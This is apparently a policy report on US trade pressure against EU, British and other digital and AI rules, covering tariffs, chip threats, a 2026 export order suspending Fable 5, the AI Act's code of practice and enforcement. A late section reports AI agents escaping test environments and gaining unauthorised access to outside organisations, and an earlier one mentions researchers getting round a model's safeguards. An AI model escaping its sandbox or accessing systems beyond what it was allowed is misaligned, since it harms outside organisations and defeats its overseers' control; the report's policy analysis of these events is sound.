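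The 15% would include existing duties. A European product with a normal duty of 3% is already charged 10% because of the forced-labour tariff, and the new tariff would add 5 points. This would bring most EU goods back to the ceiling in the 2025 trade deal, so it looks more like a replacement for the tariffs the Supreme Court struck down than a punishment for fining Google. American negotiators could still offer to reduce it in return for digital concessions, as they have with the steel tariffs.

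### Do these laws discriminate?

The American argument is strongest on which companies the rules cover. By 2024 the Commission had designated seven companies as "gatekeepers" under the DMA: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Six are American-owned, including Booking, which is based in Amsterdam but has an American parent. ByteDance is Chinese. According to Eunews (2025), American officials complained in November 2025 that the EU often sets thresholds so that they affect almost only American companies. The think tank ITIF, which receives funding from technology companies, argued for tariffs in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026).

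The Commission replies that its rules apply to "all companies that operate in the EU", according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The thresholds depend on turnover or market value and on user numbers, and a European company that met them for a listed service would have the same duties. This is a good answer by the test used earlier for AI rules, but it is incomplete because legislators also chose which services to list. They included search engines and app stores, for example, but not music streaming, where Sweden's Spotify is the leader.

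American courts have also condemned similar conduct, which weakens the US complaint. In April 2025 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the online advertising market, yet five months later Trump called the EU's fine over the same business discriminatory and threatened tariffs. Foreign governments can correctly point out that California and New York also have frontier AI safety laws, but that may not protect their own rules from similar threats.

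### Why the EU has not retaliated

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023, applies when another country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a policy. The American offer on steel seems to fit this definition. The US government could reply that keeping an existing tariff isn't a threat, or that it is only responding to discrimination.

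The procedure is slow. The Commission has up to four months to examine a case, and member states then normally have eight to ten weeks to decide whether there is coercion. Together, these two stages can take longer than the forced-labour tariffs took from start to finish. A finding of coercion needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65% of the EU's population. The EU must also try to negotiate before it acts.

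Besides tariffs, the EU's countermeasures could include restricting American services and investment, excluding American companies from public contracts or limiting their intellectual property rights. These measures matter because the United States sells the EU more services than it buys, and a tariff on goods does not apply to advertising or cloud computing.

The EU is not publicly known to have used the instrument against the United States. In January 2026 France's president, Emmanuel Macron, called for its use after Trump threatened several European countries with tariffs over Greenland, but Trump withdrew the threat within days. In 2025 the EU had prepared ordinary tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, then suspended them after reaching the trade deal.

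Several things probably hold the EU back from retaliating. European governments depend on the United States for defence and for support to Ukraine. Countries that export a lot to America or host its technology companies, as Ireland does, have more to lose than others. Cutting off American cloud services or AI models would also hurt the European businesses that use them. And once the EU had accepted a deal, retaliating would have put it at risk.

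China's experience is not encouraging either. China answered American tariffs on about $370 billion of its goods with tariffs on $100 billion of American goods. The two countries reached a partial deal in 2020, but many of the American tariffs are still in place.

Washington has options beyond tariffs. In December 2025 USTR warned the EU that American law allows fees or restrictions on foreign services, and said it would respond similarly to other countries that copied the EU. It named European companies that had benefited from access to the American market, including Mistral AI, France's leading model developer, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. A dispute about taxes could therefore lead to US fees or restrictions on a European AI company.

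### What this means for AI safety duties

The rules that governments gave up were mostly ones that had not yet started to operate.

| Rule | Stage when threatened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's digital services tax | First payment days away | Dropped |
| France's increase to 6% | Vote in parliament | Never took effect |
| South Korea's platform monopoly bill | Bill | Set aside in 2025 |
| France's 3% tax | In force | Kept |
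| EU's advertising fine on Google | Decision nearly ready | Imposed after a few days' delay |
| EU's Digital Markets Act | In force | Law unchanged, fines continued |

With so few cases, this pattern could be a coincidence. The EU is also much larger than Canada or Korea, which may matter more than the stage a rule has reached. But a plausible explanation is that a government has to admit publicly that it gave way if it repeals a working law, whereas dropping a bill just disappoints its supporters. If the pattern holds for AI, countries still drafting frontier safety duties are more exposed to trade pressure than the EU, where the pressure is more likely to soften enforcement.

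Companies have more reason to fight digital taxes and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) than safety duties. A digital tax takes a share of revenue every year, and the DMA can force a company to change how its most profitable products work. For a large company, the maximum fine under the DMA is also more than three times the maximum for breaching the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. The law firm Steptoe says the DMA and the Digital Services Act are Washington's main concerns.

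Even so, disputes about other rules could weaken safety duties. CEPA notes that people in Washington often discuss the DMA, the Digital Services Act, the AI Act and national digital taxes together. If Greer asks a government for an "outcome" on digital regulation without saying which rule has to change, the government will offer whatever it finds easiest to give up. Canada gave up billions in revenue to restart trade talks, and a testing duty would be even easier to drop because it raises no revenue.

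The size of the possible retaliation also matters more than the size of the rule. The EU exports roughly €500 billion of goods to the United States a year. If trade didn't fall, an extra 1% tariff would cost importers about €5 billion a year, more than five times the July fine on Google. European exporters would bear only part of that, but they would have good reason to ask whether any single fine was worth the tariff.

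Trump reacted most sharply to the EU within a day of fines on well-known American companies, although the laws behind those fines had been in force for years. An AI regulator might therefore hear little from Washington while developers file their risk assessments, then face its first serious tariff threat when it penalises one of them.

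## Withholding models, chips and investment

A tariff makes a country's exports more expensive, but the country keeps the technology it already uses. If a developer or its government cuts off a frontier model, the businesses and public services that rely on it may not find an equal replacement. Advanced AI chips are even harder to replace, because building a chip industry takes many years. A company can also withhold a product on its own, without an investigation or public hearing, and it doesn't have to give its real reason.

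### The threat over chips

On 25 August 2025 President Trump threatened countries with extra tariffs and restrictions on exports of "our Highly Protected Technology and Chips" if he considered their digital taxes, "Legislation, Rules, or Regulations" discriminatory (text in the Washington Examiner's *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes*). That wording could cover an AI safety law, but Trump complained about digital taxes and the regulation of online services and markets. The European Commission replied the next day that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory (Bloomberg, *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US*, 2025).

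No public evidence shows that the United States has since restricted chip exports to any country over a digital tax or rule, though it had the means to do so. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that capped chip sales to most countries, including some EU members such as Poland, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. Restricting chips would have hurt American chipmakers. Four days before Trump's threat, the EU had said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

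As with Drezner's sanctions data, the threat to restrict chips may have worked without being carried out. The think tank CSIS, in *U.S.-EU Tech Tensions*, reports that Brussels refused to repeal its laws on online content and digital markets but indicated that it might apply them more leniently. Trump had threatened tariffs and chip restrictions together, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of the chip threat.

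### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the United States did cut off foreign access to frontier models, though for a different reason. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and gave a few trusted organisations Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for defending computer systems. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The order included foreign nationals inside the United States, among them Anthropic employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

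Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The US government cited national security as its reason for the export controls, not another country's regulation. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could do the same. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

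Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers suspected another motive for the order, namely to further punish Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. That dispute was also between an American company and its own government. The episode shows that Washington can cut off foreign users within hours, but it is not evidence that Washington did so to punish a foreign rule.

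The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. The company also promised the US government expanded early access to future models, though it described this partly as a continuation of existing work.

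Commerce had never before treated remote access to a model as an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One of the two legal grounds Commerce gave concerns the risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That risk is an odd reason to exclude all foreigners, and a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. It would be an even worse reason for punishing Europe for a safety law, so the government would probably need a different legal ground to do that.

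But an order against a single country might be easier to carry out than the June order was. Anthropic would have needed to know every user's nationality, even inside the United States. Companies already block whole countries by location, so they could cut off Europe and keep serving Americans.

### How Europe reacted

The EU had more at stake than ordinary users' access to Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the order took that away days later.

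The Commission's response was restrained. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier called the models' cybersecurity risks a shared challenge and said that measures against them "should not be discriminatory against partners". *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026) also reports that the Commission saw the episode as another reason for Europe to depend less on foreign technology, and thought that existing EU laws could help manage the risks. Washington had not asked the Commission to change any of those laws, and the Commission did not offer to do so.

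European experts called the order a wake-up call but disagreed about what to do next, according to The Decoder. European developers have fallen behind, and the continent lacks large data centres and the power stations to run them. None of that can change quickly enough to help in a dispute that lasts weeks.

Export controls could also hinder safety testing. If an order like the June one were in force when the Commission demanded access to a model, the developer would need an American licence before letting the Commission's foreign staff use it. The developer might then be unable to obey both the Commission and the American government. Chatham House similarly argues that restricting foreign access shuts out other countries' AI safety institutes and so weakens the evidence on shared risks.

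### Products that companies held back from the EU

Technology companies have often delayed products in the EU or warned that they might leave. They usually blame regulation in general, but the specific law at issue has rarely been about AI safety.

| Company and product | Law mainly at issue | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: Facebook and Instagram, exit warning in 2022 | Privacy (data transfers to the US) | Stayed |
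| OpenAI: exit warning in May 2023 | Draft AI Act | Withdrew the warning within days |
| Google: Bard chatbot, 2023 | Privacy | Arrived about four months after the US launch |
| Meta: Threads, 2023 | Digital Markets Act | Arrived about five months late |
| Apple: AI features for iPhones, 2024 | Digital Markets Act | Arrived about five months late |
| Meta: AI models that process images, 2024 | Privacy (training on users' data) | Licence still excluded EU users in April 2025 |

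OpenAI's warning comes closest to a threat over safety duties. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in London that the company would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. He worried that the draft Act might classify large general-purpose models as high-risk. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. OpenAI stayed in the EU after the final Act put safety duties on the most capable models.

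In their public explanations for withholding products, Apple and Meta mostly complained about having to open their products to competitors or about limits on the use of personal data. This is informative because a company that wanted to weaken safety duties would have good reason to name them. The explanations may still be incomplete or misleading, since blaming a law is easier than admitting that a product isn't ready. Many products also launch first in English and in the United States.

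Some companies have also refused to sign all or part of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. In July 2025 Meta rejected the whole code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright provisions overreach. Meta's refusal may have been partly about the safety duties, which xAI accepted. Refusing to sign didn't remove any product from the market or exempt either company from the law.

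Anthropic had been restricting access to Mythos since April because it considered the model's hacking abilities dangerous, not to protest regulation. Even so, the EU had to spend weeks negotiating for access that a few American companies already had. A regulator in that position may be reluctant to quarrel with the developer, even if nobody has threatened it.

### The suspended US–UK technology agreement

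Promised investment can also serve as leverage, and Britain is the main recent case. On 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, which covers AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and the data centre company CoreWeave announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026).

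The agreement gave Britain very little it could insist on. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* is not legally binding and commits neither side to spend money. It takes effect only "alongside substantive progress" on the two countries' wider trade deal. This condition let Washington withhold technology cooperation over disputes unrelated to technology.

Washington paused implementation of its $40 billion technology deal with Britain in December 2025. The US objected to Britain's digital services tax, online content regulation and food standards, according to a New York Times report cited in ARY News' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain*. An unnamed official told the Financial Times that the tax was a "red herring", China Daily reported, and British officials said the Americans wanted concessions in areas the agreement didn't cover. None of these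 accounts mentions a duty to test frontier models.

In February 2026 Parliament's Business and Trade Committee asked companies what the suspension had changed (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Hugh Milward of Microsoft, which had pledged about £23 billion, said the company's investment continued "irrespective" of the deal. Ben Richardson of CoreWeave said the same of his company's plans. Both had found the deal helpful, but Richardson also mentioned planning rules and access to electricity.

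Work between the governments suffered more. Jonathan Legh-Smith, who represents Britain's quantum industry, told the committee that joint work on benchmarks and standards was hard to advance because officials had instructions not to engage. The agreement also promised closer cooperation between the two countries' AI testing bodies. Although the agreement was mostly suspended, Britain's AI Security Institute still helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release in June 2026. The developer's willingness evidently mattered more for that work than the agreement did.

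OpenAI paused its British data centre project in April 2026. It had planned to start with 8,000 AI chips and perhaps expand to 31,000. The company said it would wait for the right conditions on "regulation and the cost of energy", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The same article reports that OpenAI was cutting its spending plans before a stock market listing. The regulation was about AI and copyright, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). The pause could put pressure on Britain's copyright policy, but it is weak evidence of pressure on safety duties.

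Cooperation on nuclear energy resumed in January 2026, but a trade minister's letter in May confirmed that the rest of the agreement was still paused (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Minister of State for Trade*, 2026). In August, after Trump had threatened 100% tariffs over digital taxes, Britain said it was willing to discuss its own digital tax (Ventura, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, 2026). The tariff threat explains the timing of that statement much better than the suspended agreement, which had been on hold for eight months. By late October talks had restarted, but they were still stuck on the digital tax and online safety rules.

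British officials worry about how Washington sees their technology policy. Days before Andy Burnham became prime minister, diplomats tried to reassure the Trump administration that he wouldn't target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). A government that wants AI investment may also avoid new rules even when no other country threatens it. Just Security says critics accuse British leaders of promoting investment while delaying regulation. The desire for investment could therefore be a domestic reason for the delay to the country's AI bill.

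### When is a threat to leave believable?

Companies lose money when they leave a market, so the threat to leave is often weak. For example, a safety duty might cost a developer $30 million a year (all figures here are invented). If the developer makes $2 billion a year in a large market before that cost, it would be foolish to leave. If it makes only $20 million in a small country, complying would mean a loss of $10 million, so the threat is believable. But if the small country accepted tests the developer had already done for another regulator, the extra cost might fall to $2 million, and the developer would make $18 million by staying.

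Delaying a product costs much less than leaving the market. Suppose a new model would raise the developer's profit in the large market by 10%, and the developer holds it back for three months. The delay costs 2,000 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 50. The safety duty would cost 300 over ten years, so the delay is worthwhile if it has more than a one in six chance of getting the duty removed. The delay might cost more if customers switched to a competitor, but it is still a far more believable threat than leaving.

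Disputes over paying for news suggest that companies are more willing to withhold part of a service than all of it. In 2021 Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia over a law that would make it pay publishers, but it stayed. Facebook blocked news there for about a week, and the government amended the law. When Canada passed a similar law, Meta blocked news on its platforms there in August 2023 and was still doing so two years later. News earned Meta little, so it could block news and keep the rest of its service running. An AI developer could likewise withhold one expensive feature from a country and keep its other customers there.

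Threats over data centres are much weaker once the buildings exist. Milward told the committee that Microsoft's British infrastructure was "not on wheels". A company has more leverage before construction starts, but even then the threat works only if the government wants the project. Kirkwood notes that the British public largely opposes the planned expansion of data centres.

Governments are harder to predict than companies, because they don't bear most of the lost sales. But the United States wants its allies to buy American technology instead of Chinese, as CSIS points out, and every cut-off gives them a reason to look elsewhere. Some countries already prefer China's open models, according to Chatham House. This makes a long American ban on sales to Europe unlikely, though the June order lasted long enough to interrupt work that depended on the models.

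A safety regulator doesn't always lose when a developer refuses to release an untested model in its country, because the delay keeps people there from using the model before anyone has checked it. But an attacker elsewhere could use the model against that country's computer systems while its defenders had no access to it. The regulator would then be under pressure to admit the model quickly, and the pressure would be greatest for the models that most needed testing.

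## The EU's AI Act under American pressure

Between February 2025 and July 2026 the EU dropped a planned law on AI liability, finished a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, agreed a trade statement with the United States and postponed part of the AI Act. American officials complained about European technology rules throughout, so any of these decisions could be a case of regulatory chill. But many Europeans wanted some of these changes for their own reasons.

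### The liability directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make it easier for people to sue over harm caused by AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault led to the harm. The prospect of lawsuits might have made developers more careful, although the directive wouldn't have required anyone to test a model.

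On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the directive for withdrawal in its annual work programme, saying it did not expect agreement on it. The same day, US Vice-President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and complained about European rules on privacy and online content. The timing made the withdrawal look like a concession to American pressure.

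Vance didn't name the liability directive or threaten a penalty over it, and the Commission had prepared its work programme before he spoke. The same programme listed 36 other proposals for withdrawal, including a 2008 anti-discrimination directive unrelated to American technology companies. National governments had made little progress on the liability directive in more than two years. In 2024 the EU had adopted a new product liability law that covers defective software, including AI, so some legislators thought a second law was unnecessary.

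Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the withdrawal was meant to cut red tape and denied giving in to American pressure. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the directive, blamed industry lobbying. He may be right, but lobbying against a stalled bill is different from threatening retaliation, and no public document links the withdrawal to such a threat.

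### Four drafts of the code of practice

Nearly 1,000 companies, researchers and other participants took part in drafting the code of practice, the voluntary guide to the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. This figure comes from *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), an analysis from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
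| November 2024 | First draft lists six systemic risks |
| December 2024 | Second draft moves some risks, such as those to fundamental rights, to a lower tier |
| January 2025 | Trump takes office |
| March 2025 | Third draft weakens outside evaluation |
| April 2025 | US government objects in writing |
| July 2025 | Final code drops whistleblower protection but requires outside evaluation of most new frontier models |

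The United States sent its objection to the Commission and several European governments, according to *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025). *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) describes the detailed commentary that was included. The United States asked the EU to pause the AI Act, or at least to make the code more flexible and less prescriptive. It also wanted the code to protect trade secrets better, align more closely with the Act and have a clearer relationship with copyright law.

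This is the best evidence of American government pressure on frontier AI duties, rather than on digital taxes or competition rules. Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli report in *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* that a Commission spokesman confirmed receiving the letter, so the Commission knew about the objection. None of these accounts mentions a specific penalty, but the EU and the United States were in a tariff dispute at the time, so the Commission could easily have imagined one.

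The timing only partly fits the idea that American pressure weakened the code. Torchio and Goodger say the drafters made significant concessions, particularly in the last few months of drafting. The final version dropped a requirement for adequacy assessments as well as whistleblower protection. But the second draft had created the lower tier of risks while Joe Biden was still president, and the final code removed that tier after the American letter.

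The rules on outside evaluation followed a similar course. The human rights group WITNESS (2025) complained in March that the third draft let companies avoid outside evaluation by relying on their own expertise or on assessments of "similarly safe" models. The American letter came a month later, so it can't have caused that change. Torchio and Goodger welcomed the final code's requirement for outside evaluation of new models with systemic risk, though the code still exempts models similar to ones already found safe.

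American pressure had started before the letter. According to Fortune (2025), European lawmakers who had worked on the Act were already worried in March that lobbying by American companies and pressure from the Trump administration would lead the Commission to weaken the rules. In February, Meta's Joel Kaplan had called the code "unworkable and infeasible" and said the company would make sure the administration understood its experience. The government's letter may therefore have repeated complaints that the companies were already making directly.

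Those companies had good access to the Commission. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that large technology companies had pushed the Commission to weaken the code, as Kroet (2025) reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) object in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies received privileged access near the end of the drafting. The Commission replied that everyone had the same opportunity to take part.

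An official in the Commission's AI Office said the companies' attitude hadn't changed with the new administration (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*). If so, they would probably have sought the same concessions without Washington's help. The official had reason to play down American influence, but company lobbying is still a strong rival explanation.

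No published document shows why particular provisions were removed. Experts in the working groups told Torchio and Goodger that the Commission became much less transparent around the time of the third draft, so the months that matter most are the least documented. The loss of whistleblower protection is less serious because the AI Act separately applies the EU's general whistleblower law, but that law may not help an employee in California much, and most frontier developers are American.

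The code also came out late, on 10 July instead of 2 May. The AI Office official said participants had asked for more time to comment. The legal duties still began on 2 August 2025, despite the American request for a pause.

European companies had also asked for a pause. In a letter quoted by the legal news service Out-Law News, executives from companies including Airbus and BNP Paribas called for a two-year "clock-stop" covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission kept the frontier duties on schedule despite American and European pressure.

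Google said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final code came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the original version had, but it still worried that the Act and the code could slow AI development. News From The States lists Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI among the other signatories. The code evidently became more acceptable to developers while keeping some of its substantial safety duties.

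### What the trade statement left out

In a joint statement on their trade deal, issued on 21 August 2025, the EU and the United States agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU also promised not to introduce network usage fees, which large online services would have paid for the traffic they send. The statement doesn't mention the AI Act.

The statement does not mention the AI Act, but in it the EU promised to address American concerns about its rules on deforestation, carbon charges at the border and corporate sustainability. The Act's absence is more informative because American negotiators were able to get written promises about other European laws. If the EU had agreed to weaken the Act as part of the deal, the statement would have been an obvious place to say so.

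The omission has at least two possible explanations. The EU may have refused to include its technology laws, as the Commission maintained, or American negotiators may have cared more about digital taxes and competition rules than about model testing. Either way, the statement is not a case of regulatory chill. The two sides may still have an unwritten understanding about lenient enforcement, but nobody has published evidence of one that covers the AI Act.

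The US and the EU still disagreed about whether digital rules were negotiable. In November 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick offered lower steel tariffs in exchange for changes to the EU's digital rules, and the European Commission refused.

The Commission had been just as firm about the AI Act's timetable. After the American objections to the code, Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* reported that the Commission would go ahead with it. In July 2025 the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said, "There is no stop the clock", and ruled out a grace period or a pause, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). The Commission kept to this for frontier duties, but four months later it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems.

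### What the simplification package changed

The EU's simplification package left the safety duties for frontier models unchanged and on schedule. These duties are to evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep models secure. The Commission also kept its full powers to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models.

The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. Its main delays concern high-risk uses of AI.

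| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start under the package |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Frontier safety duties | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Commission powers and fines over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | No change |

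The package also lightened some duties. Companies still have to take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Providers have to register less information about certain systems they have judged not to be high-risk. AI in machinery moves mostly to separate safety legislation, and the Commission can limit some high-risk duties where other EU product laws offer equal protection.

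One amendment does affect the code of practice. The Commission can no longer formally approve the code through an implementing act (a binding measure that fills in the details of a law), which would have given it general validity across the EU. It can only publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate. This removes one way to pressure developers that refuse to sign, such as Meta. But the code has never replaced the Act's own duties, and the Commission can still write common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

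Some changes made the Act stricter. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, with some limits on when a provider is responsible. The AI Office also gained sole responsibility for supervising many AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, along with powers to inspect premises and fine companies. Most leading developers of such systems are American, so this change is hard to explain as a concession to Washington.

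### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

The Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on 19 November 2025, seven months after the United States had asked for the AI Act to be paused. The Commission knew about the request, so the request could have influenced the proposal. In early November, a senior EU official had told the Financial Times that Brussels was "engaging" with the Trump administration about adjustments to the AI Act and other digital laws. The official's statement is direct evidence of contact, but it does not show what the Commission would have done without that contact.

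Late technical standards better explain what the package changed. Companies can use these standards to show that a high-risk system meets the Act's general requirements. The Commission had asked two private European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver them by April 2025, but the two bodies missed the deadline. Legislators wrote in the introduction to the final law that late standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance harder than expected.

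Frontier duties depend much less on those standards, because the code of practice already gives developers detailed guidance. The EU postponed the high-risk duties and kept the frontier ones, which fits the explanation that missing standards were the main cause of the delay. If the EU had mainly wanted to satisfy Washington, it would have made more sense to relax the frontier duties, which fall mostly on American developers. The high-risk duties also affect many European banks, manufacturers and software companies.

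European governments and companies had pushed hard for a delay themselves. Sweden's prime minister asked for a pause in June 2025. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential report on European competitiveness, called for a pause covering high-risk systems. France and Germany jointly asked for a 12-month delay the day before the Commission published its proposal.

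The delay also fitted the Commission's wider effort to reduce the regulatory burden on companies. In April 2025, four months before the trade statement with the United States, the EU had postponed some corporate sustainability duties through a similar "stop-the-clock" law. This shows the EU was willing to postpone its own rules for the sake of competitiveness, although American companies had complained about the sustainability rules too.

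Lutnick made his offer on steel five days after the Commission published its proposal, so the offer can't explain the proposal. It could have influenced the later negotiations in Parliament and among national governments, but their results didn't consistently favour companies. The Commission had proposed giving companies until February 2027 to start marking content from generative systems already on sale. Legislators shortened this grace period by two months and added the ban on sexual images.

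Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The vote shows broad domestic support for the package, but not members' reasons for supporting it. American pressure may have made postponement more attractive, but the EU would probably have delayed the high-risk duties anyway.

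### Enforcement after AI agents escaped from tests

The Act already included a one-year delay in enforcing the duties on general-purpose models when the EU adopted it in 2024, so the delay isn't evidence that the Commission gave in to the Trump administration. In 2025 the AI Office did promise to be more lenient with companies that signed the code, but regulators often offer leniency in exchange for cooperation.

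The AI Office was clearly understaffed. The unit using the new powers had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. By 26 August, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. That left roughly one employee per company, even if the unit had no other work.

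Two incidents that summer gave the AI Office a more urgent case. An OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. During tests at Anthropic, a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews.

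Virkkunen announced in Dublin on 14 October that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules. She said its requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She didn't name any companies, but Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the subjects of the two inquiries.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had received the companies' replies and was assessing them. It had also asked whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations.

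As of early December, there is no known public American threat over these inquiries. The Section 301 threat in July followed fines on Google, and Washington's complaints in October were about competition rules. In June the US government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest models over security fears. That could make it awkward for Washington to argue that European security questions are unreasonable, although it might still object to a large fine.

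### Does the AI Act cover a failed test?

The companies' best legal defence may be the Act's exemption for work done before a model goes on the market. The exemption covers research, testing and development, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over the escapes, because they happened during tests.

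The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that escapes by accident and attacks another organisation's computers is acting in the real world, but its escape doesn't fit that definition well, because nobody meant to run a trial there.

The Commission has other arguments. The exemption for work before release might not apply if a company was testing a model it had already released. People familiar with the inquiries also told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI risk, said the Act shouldn't create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment, according to MLex (2026).

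That is a sensible way to read a safety law, but the companies' argument is also serious, because developers need to test dangerous abilities before release and the exemption was meant to let them. The Commission may therefore have trouble fining developers for an escape, even if it can demand better security for models already on the market.

The code of practice has a related gap. Torchio and Goodger warned in 2025 that developers would have to share a full safety report with the AI Office only when they released a model, so the office might learn about dangers too late. They recommended interim reports before release, which wouldn't settle the legal dispute but could give the office a warning before an experimental agent escaped.

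### What a delay would and would not prove

If the Commission opened the investigations in January instead of December, that alone would say almost nothing about American pressure. The AI Office has few staff, the companies' replies may be long, and the legal question is new. A small calculation with invented figures illustrates this. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the Commission is holding back because of American pressure. If so, it delays with probability 0.8, and otherwise with probability 0.6. After a delay, the chance that it is holding back is

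(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 36%

The delay raises the estimate by only about six percentage points. A leaked note in which a trade official asked the AI Office to wait for tariff talks would be much stronger evidence. If such a note had a 20% chance of becoming public when the Commission was holding back and a 1% chance otherwise, seeing one would raise the estimate from 30% to about 90%. Reports that Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič had objected to the Google fine were useful for the same reason.

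Comparing how the AI Office treats different companies would also help. If it pursued a European or Chinese developer over a similar escape but left the American cases alone, lack of staff would be a weaker excuse. But the office might reasonably begin with the clearest case.

Even if the Commission opened the investigations on time, enforcement chill could still lead it to soften the remedy later. The Act lets it accept binding commitments from a developer and close a case without a fine. Such a settlement could improve security faster than years of litigation, so the commitments would matter more than the absence of a fine.

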